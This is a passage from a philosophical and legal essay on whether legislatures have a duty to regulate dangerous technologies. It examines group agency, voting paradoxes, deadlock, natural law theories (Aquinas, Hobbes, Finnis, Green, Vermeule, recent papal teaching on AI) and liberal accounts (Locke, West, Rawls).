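No single member can pass a law either. In an assembly of 500, she needs at least 250 others to vote with her. A duty to pass the law would therefore have to belong to the assembly itself, and some people doubt that an assembly can have a duty at all. Blackstone described a state as many individuals "intending to act together as one man", and said they do this by submitting to the will of one man or of an assembly. He didn't explain how an assembly, which is also made up of many individuals, comes to have one will.

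In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that something is an agent if it has a picture of how things are, has goals for how things should be, and acts to bring the world closer to those goals. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A company can meet these conditions too. It may hold that a market is growing, aim to make a profit and build a factory, even if its staff and shareholders change and many of them privately think the factory is a mistake.

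Richard Ekins, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) that a legislature is an agent of this general kind. Its members share a standing plan to consider proposals together and to treat the majority's vote as the act of the whole assembly. They can carry out this plan while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Ekins thinks that when the plan works, the assembly chooses laws for reasons, much as a single good lawgiver would.

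Placing the duty on the assembly also explains how the duty survives an election. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735 for telling fortunes. Hart used the case to show that a law can outlive everyone who made it, because people still accept the rules that gave its makers their authority. If a legislature remains the same institution when its members change, new members can't say that the duty belonged to the people they replaced.

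### Three honest votes

List and Pettit's account has a difficulty that matters for any legislature deciding whether to regulate. Suppose an assembly has three members, A, B and C, who all agree that they should regulate a technology if and only if the hazard is grave and regulation would work.

| | Is the hazard grave? | Would regulation work? | Vote on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | For |
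| B | Yes | No | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

Suppose three legislators agree that a law should pass if, and only if, the hazard is grave and regulation would work. One believes both, one believes only that the hazard is grave, and one believes only that regulation would work. The law fails by two votes to one, even though a majority accepts each condition and every member has voted honestly and logically. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. No voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members to hold any consistent set of views, counts members equally, and settles every question by the same method, using only their views on that question.

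The assembly could avoid the contradiction by voting separately on whether the hazard is grave and whether regulation would work, and passing the law if a majority answers yes to each. Suppose that both answers are in fact yes, and that each of the three members has a 70% chance of getting each question right, independently of the other question and the other members. A majority gets a given question right 78% of the time, so the law passes about 61% of the time. If the assembly votes only on the law, each member has a 49% chance of supporting it, because she must get both questions right, and the law passes a little under half the time.

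Voting on the questions separately also produces more useless laws. If the hazard is grave but regulation wouldn't work, the assembly regulates about 17% of the time, compared with 11% if it votes only on the law. Separate votes still seem worthwhile when the hazard could kill a million people and a useless law would only waste some money. They are less worthwhile if the useless law would also keep good medicines off the market.

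If the country needed the law and the assembly had a duty to pass it, the assembly failed in that duty even though all three members voted honestly. Ekins's account suggests that the assembly didn't contradict itself, because it only rejected one proposal and never voted on the two questions, so it had no view about them. But being consistent doesn't fulfil a duty to protect the public.

Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question. List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible for a wrong even when no member is fully responsible. They cite the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but no court convicted anyone. The three members are easier to excuse than the ferry's managers, since they may have examined the evidence with great care.

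They may still be at fault for giving up too early if all three went home after the vote without discussing a compromise. C thinks regulation works but the hazard is slight, so he might support a cheaper and lighter law. A would presumably prefer that to nothing, and the two of them are a majority.

### Deadlock

Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Whether a divided legislature is able to act is especially important for Leslie Green's theory of the duty to govern, which starts from the ability to govern.

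Suppose one chamber of a legislature wants to license the makers of a dangerous technology, the other wants to let victims sue them, and each rejects the other's bill every year for ten years. The legislature can still pass a law, though it is natural to say that it can't. It has the legal power, its members know how to vote, and there would be a law by the evening if enough of them voted for one bill. Only their own choices prevent it. They can't use inability as an excuse, just as a man who has the £100 he owes can't escape the debt by saying he is unable to pay when he just doesn't want to.

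Some legislatures are unable to act. A state legislature in a federation may have no power over products sold across state borders, in which case any law it passed on the subject would be void. It can't have a duty to pass such a law, though it might have a duty to ask the national legislature to pass one.

Lacking a majority does not seem to excuse an assembly from a duty to legislate. Few people would say that a company is free of its duty to recall a lethal product just because its directors can't agree. One could object that an assembly has no will apart from its members' votes, so without a majority it is unable to act rather than unwilling. This objection has some force, because each member can truthfully say that she can't produce a majority alone, but the same reasoning would excuse the company.

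A legislature's own rules can also stop it from passing a law. Suppose that a chamber of 100 requires 60 votes to end debate, that 55 members want the law, and that 51 could change the rule. Because the 55 have enough votes to change the rule, they can't say that they were unable to act. They might still have good reasons to keep the rule, and those reasons might even outweigh the duty to pass the law.

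Honest disagreement is a better excuse. B can't make himself believe that regulation works, and it would be strange to demand that he vote as if he did. This excuse is strongest when the disagreement about the risk is reasonable. But it excuses B for being wrong, as a careful doctor might be excused for a mistaken diagnosis. It doesn't show that the assembly was unable to pass the law.

### A member's duty and the assembly's

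If the assembly has a duty to pass a law, each member has a duty to do her share. She can look at the evidence, propose a bill, bargain with people who want a different one and vote honestly. She can do all of this even when there is no chance of a majority, so deadlock doesn't excuse her. The duty doesn't require her to vote for every bill presented as a safety measure. A member who believes a law is useless does nothing wrong by opposing it, but she should ask whether a different law would work.

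A member can do her duty while the assembly fails in its own, as A did if she tried hard to find a compromise. A member can also fail in his duty while the assembly does its own, as when a good law passes by 60 votes to 40 but one of the 60 ignored the evidence and voted for it because a donor asked him to.

We can't reduce the assembly's duty to a duty on each member to change the result. Suppose a bill fails by 70 votes to 30. It would still have failed if any one of the 70 had supported it. If a member does wrong only when his own vote decides the outcome, none of the 70 did wrong, even if they all opposed the bill for selfish reasons.

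Bentham's argument is also much weaker against duties on individual members. He said that the law can punish members of a supreme body for what they do separately without making the body any less supreme, and that this happened every day. A law that punishes a member for taking bribes binds her whether or not anything binds the assembly. So even someone who accepts the command theory can accept that each member has legal duties about how she does her job, although few people would want a court to punish her for voting the wrong way.

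## Natural law accounts of the duty to govern

A legislature can have a duty to legislate, but showing that any legislature does have one requires a further argument, which natural law theorists offer. They think that people can discover by reasoning some truths about how to live together, and that these truths bind rulers whether or not anyone has enacted them. On this view, somebody has to look after the community, and whoever has that job must do it. A ruler can fail in this duty even if no subject is entitled to complain.

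### Aquinas on law and choice

The thirteenth-century friar Thomas Aquinas is the most influential natural law theorist. *The Natural Law Theory of St. Thomas Aquinas* gives his definition of law as "an ordinance of reason for the common good", made and promulgated by whoever has care of the community. The common good means the conditions that allow all members of a community to pursue worthwhile lives.

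The duty to make law comes from having care of the people, since a definition of law alone doesn't oblige anyone to make one. In a passage on Aquinas.cc, Aquinas argues that directing something towards an end is the business of whoever the end belongs to. The common good belongs to the whole people, so either they make the law or a public person who has care of them makes it in their place. A babysitter who lets a child walk into the road has failed, even if the parents never mentioned roads. By the same reasoning, a legislature that has care of 100 million people fails them if it ignores a technology that could kill a million.

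Aquinas also explained why reason alone doesn't always tell the legislature which law to pass. Some laws are conclusions drawn from natural law, as the rule against killing follows from the principle that people shouldn't harm each other. Other laws are more like a builder's decisions, because the general idea of a house limits the builder but doesn't settle its particular shape. Natural law similarly requires that wrongdoers be punished but leaves lawmakers to decide how. Aquinas called this sort of choice *determinatio*, usually translated as "determination".

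Suppose the legislature in the country of 100 million can choose between two laws. One requires three months of safety tests, removes 80% of the risk and costs $1 billion a year. The other sets up a licensing system, removes 90% of the risk and costs $2 billion a year. At $10 million for each expected death avoided, the tests are worth $8 billion a year and the licences $9 billion. Each law therefore leaves the country $7 billion a year better off than no law, and the legislature has no reason to prefer either.

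Even if the legislature has no specific duty to require tests and no specific duty to require licences, it may still have a duty to require one or the other. Similarly, parents must give their children dinner, though they needn't serve rice and they needn't serve potatoes. Each year that lawmakers spend arguing over which of the two laws to pass adds at least 800 expected deaths.

Determination also partly answers Bentham's complaint that a duty to make law is empty, because it allows a range of laws but not every law. A law that cost $2 billion a year and removed 1% of the risk would save 10 expected lives, worth $100 million. A legislature that passed it could not claim that the law was one of several reasonable choices.

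### Hobbes's sovereign

In chapter 30 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that the job of the sovereign, whether a monarch or an assembly, is "the procuration of the safety of the people". Hobbes thought that the law of nature obliges the sovereign to do this, and that the sovereign must account for it only to God.

For Hobbes, safety included both survival and the comforts that people earn by lawful work without endangering the state. He thought good laws should be clear and necessary, and compared them to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without stopping them. His sovereign therefore couldn't ignore a dangerous technology, but would have to consider its benefits as well as the deaths it might cause.

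Hobbes thought that no subject could claim this protection as her due, because subjects authorise everything the sovereign does, and a subject who accuses him of wronging her is accusing herself. He accepted that a sovereign can commit "iniquity" but denied that he can do his subjects "injury". He therefore describes the kind of duty this report concerns, one that the sovereign can breach without wronging any subject.

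Even if no individual has a right to protection, God may have a right that rulers provide it, and it isn't obvious what remains of the duty for people who don't believe in him. Hobbes called the laws of nature theorems about how to stay alive, which become laws properly speaking only when God commands them. Without the command, a sovereign seems to have a prudential reason to keep his subjects safe, because he needs them and because, on Hobbes's account, they stop owing him obedience once he can no longer protect them. But he has little prudential reason to worry about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster if he expects to die in ten years. A secular defender of the duty has to explain why it binds a ruler who would do perfectly well without fulfilling it.

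### Finnis's argument

John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher who taught for many years at Oxford, gave the best-known modern answer in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He thought that reason can identify some basic goods, including life, knowledge and friendship, without assuming that God exists. His argument about government runs roughly as follows:

1. People need certain shared conditions in order to pursue these goods, and these conditions make up the common good.
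2. There are usually several reasonable ways to secure them, and people have to act on the same one.
3. A group can settle on one way only if everybody agrees or if somebody has authority to decide.
4. A large community can't rely on everybody agreeing, so somebody must decide with authority.
5. The task falls on those who can in fact settle the matter, because others will go along with what they decide.
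6. Their right to rule is ancillary to this responsibility: they have it because they need it to do the job.

Finnis derives the ruler's right to govern from what needs doing, whereas many theories begin with the right and then ask what the ruler owes in return. If he is correct, a legislature that claims the right to make law about a technology but denies any responsibility for it has misunderstood why it has the right.

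The third step is easiest to accept for the rules of the road, because everyone would rather drive on the same side and hardly anyone cares which. It is harder to accept for dangerous technologies, because interests conflict. Suppose five companies make a technology, and each is responsible for 200 expected deaths a year. Tests that cost each company $300 million a year would prevent those deaths, a benefit worth $2 billion a year to the public. But a company that tests alone bears the full cost and may lose customers to the other four. All five could agree to test, but any of them could break the agreement, and a sixth company could enter the market.

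Regulating dangerous technology requires some people to accept a loss for the sake of others, so it involves more than choosing between equally good rules. Finnis used "coordination" broadly enough to cover such cases, and he thought the common good gives people reason to accept fair burdens. An opponent who accepts authority over which side of the road to drive on could still reject authority to impose losses. But the need for a decision is, if anything, greater when the technology's makers have a motive to hold out.

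Finnis's argument shows how someone could establish the duty before settling to whom it is owed. It doesn't begin with any citizen's claim-right to a particular law, and it couldn't easily do so, since reason may not require any particular law. But Finnis treated respect for human rights as part of the common good, so he could say that the duty is owed to the people it protects.

### Green on whoever can do the job

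In *The Duty to Govern* (2007), the legal philosopher Leslie Green examines this line of thought. Its central idea, which he calls task-efficacy, is that the duty to govern falls on whoever can perform a necessary public task effectively. In one of his examples, the signals fail at a busy junction and a passer-by finds that drivers follow her when she waves them through. Nobody appointed her, but it would be wrong for her to leave before the job was done because she was bored.

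Another of his examples, military occupation, is more troubling. An army that invades a country unlawfully has no right to be there, but it may have destroyed the only government that could keep the streets safe. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to take all measures in its power to restore public order. This requirement seems right, and it shows that a duty to govern can fall on someone who had no prior right to govern. The example is also a reason not to derive too much from the duty, since few people think an occupier who runs the country well may stay.

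Green finds it hard to say who has the capacity to govern. People usually obey a body partly because they believe it has a right to rule, so its ability to settle matters depends on its supposed right. But that right was meant to depend on its ability. The passer-by directing traffic avoids this problem because drivers follow her only to get across the junction. A legislature that wants to impose losses on powerful companies can't rely on them to obey for that kind of reason.

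Lawmakers don't have to be sure that they understand a technology well enough before they regulate it. If removing the risk is worth $10 billion a year, a law that costs $2 billion a year and would remove the whole risk if it worked is worth passing if it has more than a 20% chance of working. The chance would need to be higher if a botched law would do further harm. A legislature can also reduce its ignorance by hiring people who know more than its members do.

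A harder problem arises when several bodies could act. The legislature could pass a law, a health minister might be able to issue an order, and the courts could develop rules as people sue. That somebody must act doesn't show that the legislature must. If ten strong swimmers see a child drowning, each can hope that another will go in. One can reply that the constitution assigns lawmaking to the legislature, but then the legislature has the duty partly because of the constitution, not just because it is able to act.

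The legislature can usually give a minister or a regulator the power to deal with the technology, which they can't give themselves. A body that can assign a task seems to have at least the duty to make sure that somebody has it. Lawmakers don't need to pass a detailed statute if an existing agency already has the powers, the money and the will to use them, but they do have to check whether the minister will act.

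Green also thinks it is difficult to show that a task is necessary. People need food, but it doesn't follow that the government must run the farms. The defender of task-efficacy has to show both that people need something and that they need an authority to provide it. The five companies' motive to skip tests is evidence that people need an authority to protect them from the technology. Whether they need the protection itself depends on how one looks at the danger. In a country of 100 million where about 1% of the population dies every year, the technology adds an average of 1,000 deaths to the usual million. Judged by that average, the country could manage without a law. But if the disaster comes, the number of deaths doubles in a single year, and it would be strange to say that preventing this was unnecessary.

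He concludes that the duty to govern may be narrower than the right to govern. Most people think a government may build concert halls or host the Olympics, but it has no duty to do so. This is a problem for Finnis's last step, because a right that exists only so that necessary tasks get done shouldn't extend much beyond those tasks. It is less of a problem for the duty to control a technology that could kill a million people, since the duty to govern presumably covers that if it covers anything.

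Green also discusses climate change, where the necessary task is beyond any single government. If a duty requires ability, no state has a duty to stabilise the climate by itself, but it may have a duty to do its part or to help create a body that can do the rest. If half of the risk in the country of 100 million comes from products made abroad, its legislature can't remove that half alone, but removing the other half is still worth $5 billion a year.

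Green has doubts about handing the core tasks of governing to private bodies. Suppose the five companies run a safety board that removes 90% of the risk, and no law the legislature could write would do better. If ability were all that mattered, the task would belong to the board. But the board would be judging its own member companies, which could dissolve it after a bad quarter, and the public couldn't vote it out. It seems more plausible that the legislature may rely on the board but must still check that it works and be ready to replace it.

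### Making rights specific

In *Legislated Rights* (2018), Grégoire Webber, Richard Ekins and four colleagues, several of them influenced by Finnis, opposed the view that courts protect human rights while legislatures pursue the general welfare, often at the expense of rights. Ekins replied to critics of the book in *Legislated Rights in the Anglo-American Tradition*, where he argued that the guiding aim of legislatures should be to protect and promote human rights. They do so by turning broad standards into relatively precise law.

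"Everyone has a right to life" mentions a person and a good but doesn't specify who has to do what. MacLeod explains in *The Legislature*, an essay on the book, that the book uses Hohfeld's scheme to show how little an unspecified right settles. The right to life doesn't specify how much testing a manufacturer must do, or whether a citizen can sue if there was none. A law could require three months of tests by an independent laboratory and let anyone injured by an untested product sue the maker. Citizens would then have definite claim-rights they lacked before.

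If definite rights come from legislation, individuals may have no right to protection *because* the legislature has done nothing. The legislature then can't cite the lack of a right as its reason for continuing to do nothing. A natural law theorist can therefore accept the holdings in *DeShaney* and *Castle Rock* and still think that lawmakers are failing in their duty.

But showing that legislatures are good at specifying rights does not show that they must specify them. MacLeod reads the book as an argument about competence, and he thinks it underrates the part that custom and private rights play in specifying what people may claim. Judges can also specify rights, one lawsuit at a time. That might work for the factory with the lethal fumes, but the first lawsuit over the technology would probably come after the disaster.

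A legislature can also be defective without breaking a duty. Ekins compares the study of legislatures to medicine, in which doctors use an idea of the healthy body to recognise disease, even if nobody is perfectly healthy. By this standard, a legislature that never deliberates about a grave danger is defective. That does not show that it has broken a duty, since a heart that stops beating is defective but does nothing wrong. To show that, one has to add that legislators chose their office and can do better, which most of them would find hard to deny.

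### Vermeule's common good constitutionalism

Adrian Vermeule, a professor of constitutional law at Harvard, brought this tradition into arguments about the US Constitution with *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022). His main opponents are originalists, who think judges should follow the meaning the Constitution had when it was adopted. In *Enriching Legal Theory*, Vermeule replies that nobody can understand an enacted text without relying on background principles of justice. When we read a statute, we assume that lawmakers were making a reasoned effort to serve the public, not to enrich their relatives. He also accepts that people can reasonably disagree about determinations.

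This helps once a legislature has passed a statute. If the statute required makers of the technology to take "reasonable precautions", a judge who agreed with Vermeule would read the phrase as an attempt to protect the public, and would probably let a regulator demand serious tests. Without a statute, the judge has nothing to interpret. Vermeule quotes the medieval jurist Baldus de Ubaldis, who held that a prince's decree excluding natural law from his enactments isn't law. A judge could use that principle to reject a bad decree, but not to create one that the prince never issued.

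His theory is therefore mainly about the power to govern and how to interpret its use. One could derive a duty by adding Aquinas's idea that the lawmaker has care of the community, but that duty might not fall on Congress in particular. In a 2020 essay, Vermeule favoured a powerful president heading a powerful bureaucracy, and a reader who combined this with task-efficacy could conclude that the duty to control dangerous technology falls mostly on the executive. Congress would still have to provide the money and, in most cases, the legal authority.

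### Vatican teaching on AI

The Catholic Church has applied natural law ideas to AI since January 2025, when two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*. It says regulatory frameworks should keep companies and other legal bodies accountable for the consequences of AI. It also says that some researchers' concern that AI could threaten humanity's survival demands serious attention, but it considers misuse by malicious people more pressing. It spreads responsibility across developers, users and regulators, and says little about what legislatures in particular must do.

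In June 2025, Pope Leo XIV told members of parliament from 68 countries that they have a responsibility to promote and protect the common good, independently of special interests (Leo XIV, 2025, *Audience with Members of Parliament*). He recommended natural law as a compass for legislating and said that politics cannot ignore a challenge as large as AI. This is a duty to pay attention to AI, and perhaps to respond, but a parliament could fulfill it without passing a law.

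In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV writes that public authorities have a "delicate duty" to reconcile sectional interests with justice and the common good. He says that appeals to ethics are not enough and that AI requires robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility. He also wants politicians capable of slowing things down. PBS headlined its report *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026).

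This comes close to a duty to legislate, but it is fairly general, and the encyclical's more specific remarks are sometimes weaker. On protecting children online, for instance, Leo XIV calls it "appropriate" for legislators to set age limits and hold service providers accountable. He doesn't propose a level of danger above which a legislature must act. He also doesn't suggest that the duty exists without a right-holder, since he describes the right to life as the first of the human rights.

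Leo XIV notes that private companies now drive technological development and have more resources than many governments. This bears directly on task-efficacy, because if ability were enough, these companies would seem to be the natural rulers of the technology. He rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He relies instead on the principle of subsidiarity, which says that higher-level bodies shouldn't take over what individuals, families and local groups can do for themselves. People usually direct this principle against the state, but Leo treats the largest technology companies as the higher level and asks states to set fair rules for them.

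Leo also holds that the common good is more than the sum of individual benefits, which conflicts with valuing a protective law by adding up individuals' small interests. A disaster that killed a million people would also wreck hospitals, schools and people's trust in one another, and the sum leaves out these losses. On Leo's account, the legislature would probably have a stronger reason to act than the sum implies, though he offers no method for deciding how much stronger.

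A reader who isn't Catholic has no reason to accept any of this on the pope's authority, but natural law theorists generally agree that she should be able to test it by reasoning.

### Whether anyone knows what the common good is

The most obvious objection to these theories is that people disagree about the common good. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum complained that Vermeule says a lot about it but very little about what it consists of. Vermeule replied that the tradition defines it in terms of justice, peace and abundance, and the regulation of health, safety and morals. Many people would accept everything on this list except the regulation of morals.

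A theory that is vague in general can still give a clear answer in a particular case. People who disagree about religion, sex and the purpose of education nearly all agree that a disaster that killed a million of their neighbours would be bad. Natural lawyers need only this agreement to say that the danger concerns the common good.

Disagreement returns when protecting people from a technology also means losing lives it would have saved. Suppose that the technology also produces cures that save 2,000 lives a year. A ban would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the 2,000 people the cures would have saved each year would die. Three months of tests would delay the cures, which would cause about 500 deaths once, and would then save 800 lives a year. Someone who thinks it is much worse to kill people than to fail to save them might still support the ban, and someone who counts lives would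 prefer the tests, but both would think it wrong to do nothing.

But this agreement doesn't always hold. Suppose the cures save 20,000 lives a year and a safer technology will replace this one after three years. The tests would then cause about 5,000 deaths and prevent 2,400. A legislator who expects this can oppose the tests without neglecting the common good. His opponents may think the replacement is decades away, in which case the tests are well worth having. Natural law requires both sides to pursue the common good, but it can't establish which of them is right about the replacement. That limits the theory, though any other account of the duty would face the same factual uncertainty.

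### Whether the theory licenses paternalism

Another objection is that a government could use its care of the whole community to justify running people's lives. Hobbes said that laws should stop people from hurting themselves through rashness. *Public Good*, an essay by Finnis on Aquinas, concedes that Aquinas is easily read as saying the state should aim at the complete virtue of every citizen. On that reading, Aquinas thought that outlawing every vice, or trying to make people virtuous too quickly, was unwise but not beyond the state's proper business. Finnis argues for a narrower interpretation, on which the common good of the state is mainly justice and peace between people.

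Leo XIV also warns against paternalistic government and wants decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect, a principle called subsidiarity. This is reassuring about his intentions, but the principle is flexible. Someone has to decide when families or local groups can no longer manage alone, and that is usually the state.

The objection has little force against a law that protects people from dangers created by others. Suppose that 60 million people in the country use the technology and 40 million don't. If the disaster kills people at random, it will kill about 400,000 nonusers. Protecting them isn't paternalistic, and preventing their share of the expected deaths, 400 a year, is worth $4 billion a year. The legislature could therefore justify either of the two laws, which cost $1 billion and $2 billion, without counting any users. But a natural lawyer who wanted to ban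 a product that could harm only the adults who chose to buy it would have to defend paternalism directly.

Letting rulers decide which tasks are necessary carries a more serious danger. A government could exaggerate a technology's risks to control who uses it, then say it was only doing its duty. Finnis holds that rulers lose their authority when they use it against the common good, but this offers little protection if the rulers themselves judge whether they have done so. Hobbes accepted this consequence and left it to God to judge rulers. Anyone who rejects that position needs some account of how citizens can check a government that claims to be protecting them.

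## Liberal accounts of the duty to protect by law

Liberal theories start from the freedom of individuals and treat government as something people set up for limited purposes. The early liberals thought the main purpose was safety, which leaves room for a duty to govern. But liberals also worry a great deal about rulers who use protection as an excuse for control.

### Locke on preservation

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) strongly influenced the American founders. In section 134 he wrote that the first natural law, "which is to govern even the legislative itself", is the preservation of society and, as far as the public good allows, of every person in it.

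Locke gives his reasons earlier in the book. Without a government, he thought, each person ought to preserve himself and, when his own survival isn't at stake, to preserve the rest of mankind as much as he can. Each person also has the power to do what this requires, including punishing attackers. When people form a society they hand these powers over to it, and Locke described the legislature's power as the joint power of all the members. The legislature therefore seems to take on the duty along with the power. In the country of 100 million people, the licensing law that removes 90% of the risk costs $2 billion a year, or $20 each. If each citizen ought to help save the others when it costs him little, it would be odd for the assembly that acts for all of them to be free to ignore the danger.

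Locke thought that preservation sometimes requires action, though one could read his law as only a limit. He stressed that a legislature may never destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects, and a legislature that does nothing hasn't done any of these things. But he also argued that the executive may have to act without the law, or even against it, as when someone must pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. A technology with a known yearly risk is a more natural subject for the legislature because, unlike a sudden fire, it leaves time to pass a statute.

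Locke's fundamental law of nature requires the legislature to preserve society first, and then each of its members as far as the public good allows. The first part covers a technology that could kill everybody. Society would survive a technology that could kill 1% of the population, so the legislature's duty to regulate it would rest on the second part, which doesn't apply when saving people would damage the public good. A law that leaves the country $7 billion a year better off doesn't raise that problem.

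Locke thought that people must preserve one another because they are God's workmanship and belong to him. His account, like Hobbes's, relies on God, so unbelievers need another basis for the duty.

### Protection in return for allegiance

A second liberal argument is that the government owes people protection because they obey it. Gans (2025), in *Equality and Protection*, describes this as an old principle and says it underlies the Declaration of Independence, which says that people institute governments to secure their rights. Heyman (1991), in *The First Duty of Government*, traced protection as a fundamental right through the early state constitutions and argued that the Fourteenth Amendment placed a duty of protection on every state. On his view, Wisconsin had a constitutional duty to protect Joshua DeShaney. Heyman's title echoes Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in *Marbury v.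 Madison* (1803) that one of the first duties of government is to give people the protection of the laws when they are injured. But Marshall was writing about remedies for injuries the law already recognised, and providing those is a narrower duty than writing new law.

Under a government, people give up some means of defending themselves and rely on the law instead. Suppose a man stores dynamite in a shed beside your house. Without a government, you could carry it away yourself, but under one you would be guilty of burglary. A citizen who fears a dangerous technology can't break into the factory and smash the machines, because the state would put her in prison. Since the state has taken away her means of defending herself, it ought to provide something in their place.

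American courts accept a version of this reasoning for prisoners, whom the state must keep reasonably safe. Most citizens are much better placed than prisoners because they can move house, campaign or sue. But moving does not protect them from a disaster that kills people at random across the whole country.

A single citizen gave up very little, because she could never have stopped a large company on her own. But 100 million people acting together could have stopped it, and they gave up that power too.

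The exchange argument has other weaknesses. If the government breaks its side of the bargain, the obvious consequence is that citizens no longer have to obey, which is an absurd response to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death. The argument also covers only those who owe allegiance. This includes children, because the common law held that they owe it from birth, but it excludes people not yet born and foreigners abroad, even if the technology could kill them. If the disaster comes in sixty years, many of its victims will have been born into a society that had already accepted the risk. Locke's law of preservation deals with them better, because the society the legislature must preserve will include them.

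### West on questions for courts and questions for legislators

Robin West, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, has done the most to revive the idea of a legislature's duty in American constitutional theory. In *Unenumerated Duties* (2006), she describes the duty to legislate for the public good as fundamental to both classical and modern liberal theory, but finds almost no discussion in liberal constitutional theory of whether the Constitution could be a basis for that duty.

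Her explanation is that constitutional lawyers turn questions about good government into questions for judges. She calls this habit the "legal question doctrine", and West (2006), in *The Constitution's Political Deficit*, breaks it into three steps:

1. People ask whether the state ought to do something, such as control the flow of guns, and lawyers ask instead whether the Constitution permits or requires it.
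2. Because the Constitution is law, they treat this as a question about what the law is.
3. Because they think that the law is whatever courts will enforce, they treat it as a question about how judges would rule.

By the third step, a lawyer has stopped asking whether the legislature must control the dangerous technology. The lawyer will say that no court would order it to, and regard the matter as closed. West thinks this habit has damaged Congress too, because people expect moral reasoning from the Supreme Court and horse trading from Congress, which "withers not so much from corruption, as from disuse".

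Each step contains a mistake, or at least an assumption one can reject. A policy can be constitutional and still be very bad, and a judge's refusal to enforce a duty may have more to do with the role of judges than with whether the duty exists. In *Katrina, the Constitution, and the Legal Question Doctrine*, West (2006) finds it plausible that states have constitutional obligations to the poor, but plain that no American court will impose them. She advises people who agree with her to take their arguments to legislatures.

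Legal training reinforces the habit of looking to courts rather than legislatures. West (2011), in *Toward the Study of the Legislated Constitution*, points out that American law students learn law mainly from appeal court decisions, in books that print portraits of great judges. They know who wrote the leading opinions on negligence but not who wrote the Social Security Act, and few of their teachers suggest that a new statute might be the right answer to an unresolved legal question.

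West also thinks that the focus on individual rights hides harms. Ronald Dworkin, who compared rights to trumps, held that rights are a better focus for political morality than duties, because it is clearer who has them. West (2010), in *Rights, Harms, and Duties*, replies that the harms a right overrides are forgotten, like a trumped card on the discard pile. Suppose a court struck down the law against the dangerous technology, ruling that companies had a constitutional right to sell it. The 1,000 expected deaths a year would drop out of the discussion, although nobody had shown that the right was worth that many lives. A legislator who began with her duties would at least have to take those deaths into account.

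Dworkin was right that one can usually name the person who holds a right, but naming them is much less helpful when 100 million people each have a small stake in the same law. In such cases it is easier to say who ought to deal with the danger.

### The legislated Constitution

West proposes that there are in effect two Constitutions. The "adjudicated" Constitution is what courts make of the text, and the "legislated" Constitution is what a conscientious legislator finds in it when deciding what to do. In *A Response to Goodwin Liu* (2006), West explains that a judge asks what the law is, whereas a legislator asks what the law should be.

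West's main example is the Fourteenth Amendment, under which no state may "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". In *The Missing Jurisprudence of the Legislated Constitution* (2009), she argues that the Supreme Court has in effect replaced "of" with "against", reading the clause mainly as protection against laws that irrationally discriminate between groups. She thinks the clause is most naturally read as treating law as a good that protects people from other evils, and the absence of law as the evil to be prevented. On this reading, a state can violate the clause by failing to legislate.

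She considers why the Court reads the clause so narrowly. The judges may want to require only what they can enforce, since it is easier to strike down a law than to make a legislature write one. Their reasons may also be political, though she doubts this. She suggests that judges have applied their own professional ideal to lawmakers. A good judge treats like cases alike and stays faithful to the past, so judges assume that a legislature treats people equally if it avoids irrational distinctions. This ideal suits legislators poorly, because the purpose of legislating is to change things.

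The first explanation seems sufficient, and West accepts elsewhere that courts can't in practice enforce rights to government services. That explanation serves her argument just as well. In 1978 the legal scholar Lawrence Sager argued that when courts hold back from enforcing a constitutional norm because of their own limitations, the norm still binds other officials in full. If so, legislators can learn little about their duties from the Court's narrow reading of the clause.

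West admits that lawyers currently have no theory of law to support the legislated Constitution. She thinks they would need to accept four claims: that natural law guides legislation as well as limiting it, that constitutional law is part of this guidance, that the state has a moral, legal and constitutional duty to act in everyone's interest, and that law exists to protect people from each other as well as from the state. The third claim is more or less the conclusion she wants, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the duty. Her case depends on how well the theory as a whole fits the constitutional text and history.

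Gans recounts that a convention of Black Virginians appealed in 1865 for "that protection which we so much need", at a time when Southern states ignored white violence against Black people. By his account, the Congress that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment considered a simple ban on racial classifications and chose a command of equal protection instead. In the following years Congress passed laws against Klan violence and laws that provided freed people with food, clothing, health care and schools. This is good evidence that the drafters wanted states to act. It is weaker evidence of a duty to control a danger that threatens everyone alike, because the drafters were responding to states that protected white people but not Black people.

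The word "equal" causes a problem here, because a state with no law about the dangerous technology leaves everybody equally unprotected. Bernick (2021) thinks the clause requires states to carry out impartially the laws that protect life, liberty and property, and to give people impartial access to the courts. On that reading, a state with no law on the subject has nothing to carry out. West has to say that "protection" is a separate requirement, so that a state which abandons everybody equally still violates the clause. The text allows West's reading but hardly requires it. The clause also binds the states and doesn't mention Congress.

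Even if West is right, legislators would still judge their own performance. She suggests that talented law graduates clerk for members of Congress, as they already do for judges. This might well produce better arguments, but it would help only modestly when lawmakers don't want to hear them.

### Rawls and Shiffrin on what citizens owe one another

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the liberal philosopher John Rawls offers a ground for the duty to protect by law. He argues that everyone has a natural duty of justice, which requires them to support just institutions that already exist and to help establish just arrangements that don't, at least when they can do so without too great a burden on themselves. His argument doesn't appeal to God, and the duty applies to people whether or not they have agreed to anything.

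Legislators have this duty like everyone else, and they have far more opportunity to fulfil it. Most citizens can only write letters and vote, but a member of the assembly can introduce a bill. Losing the next election for supporting it would be a real sacrifice, but it is hard to regard that as too much to ask for her share in preventing 1,000 deaths a year, especially since she chose to run for office.

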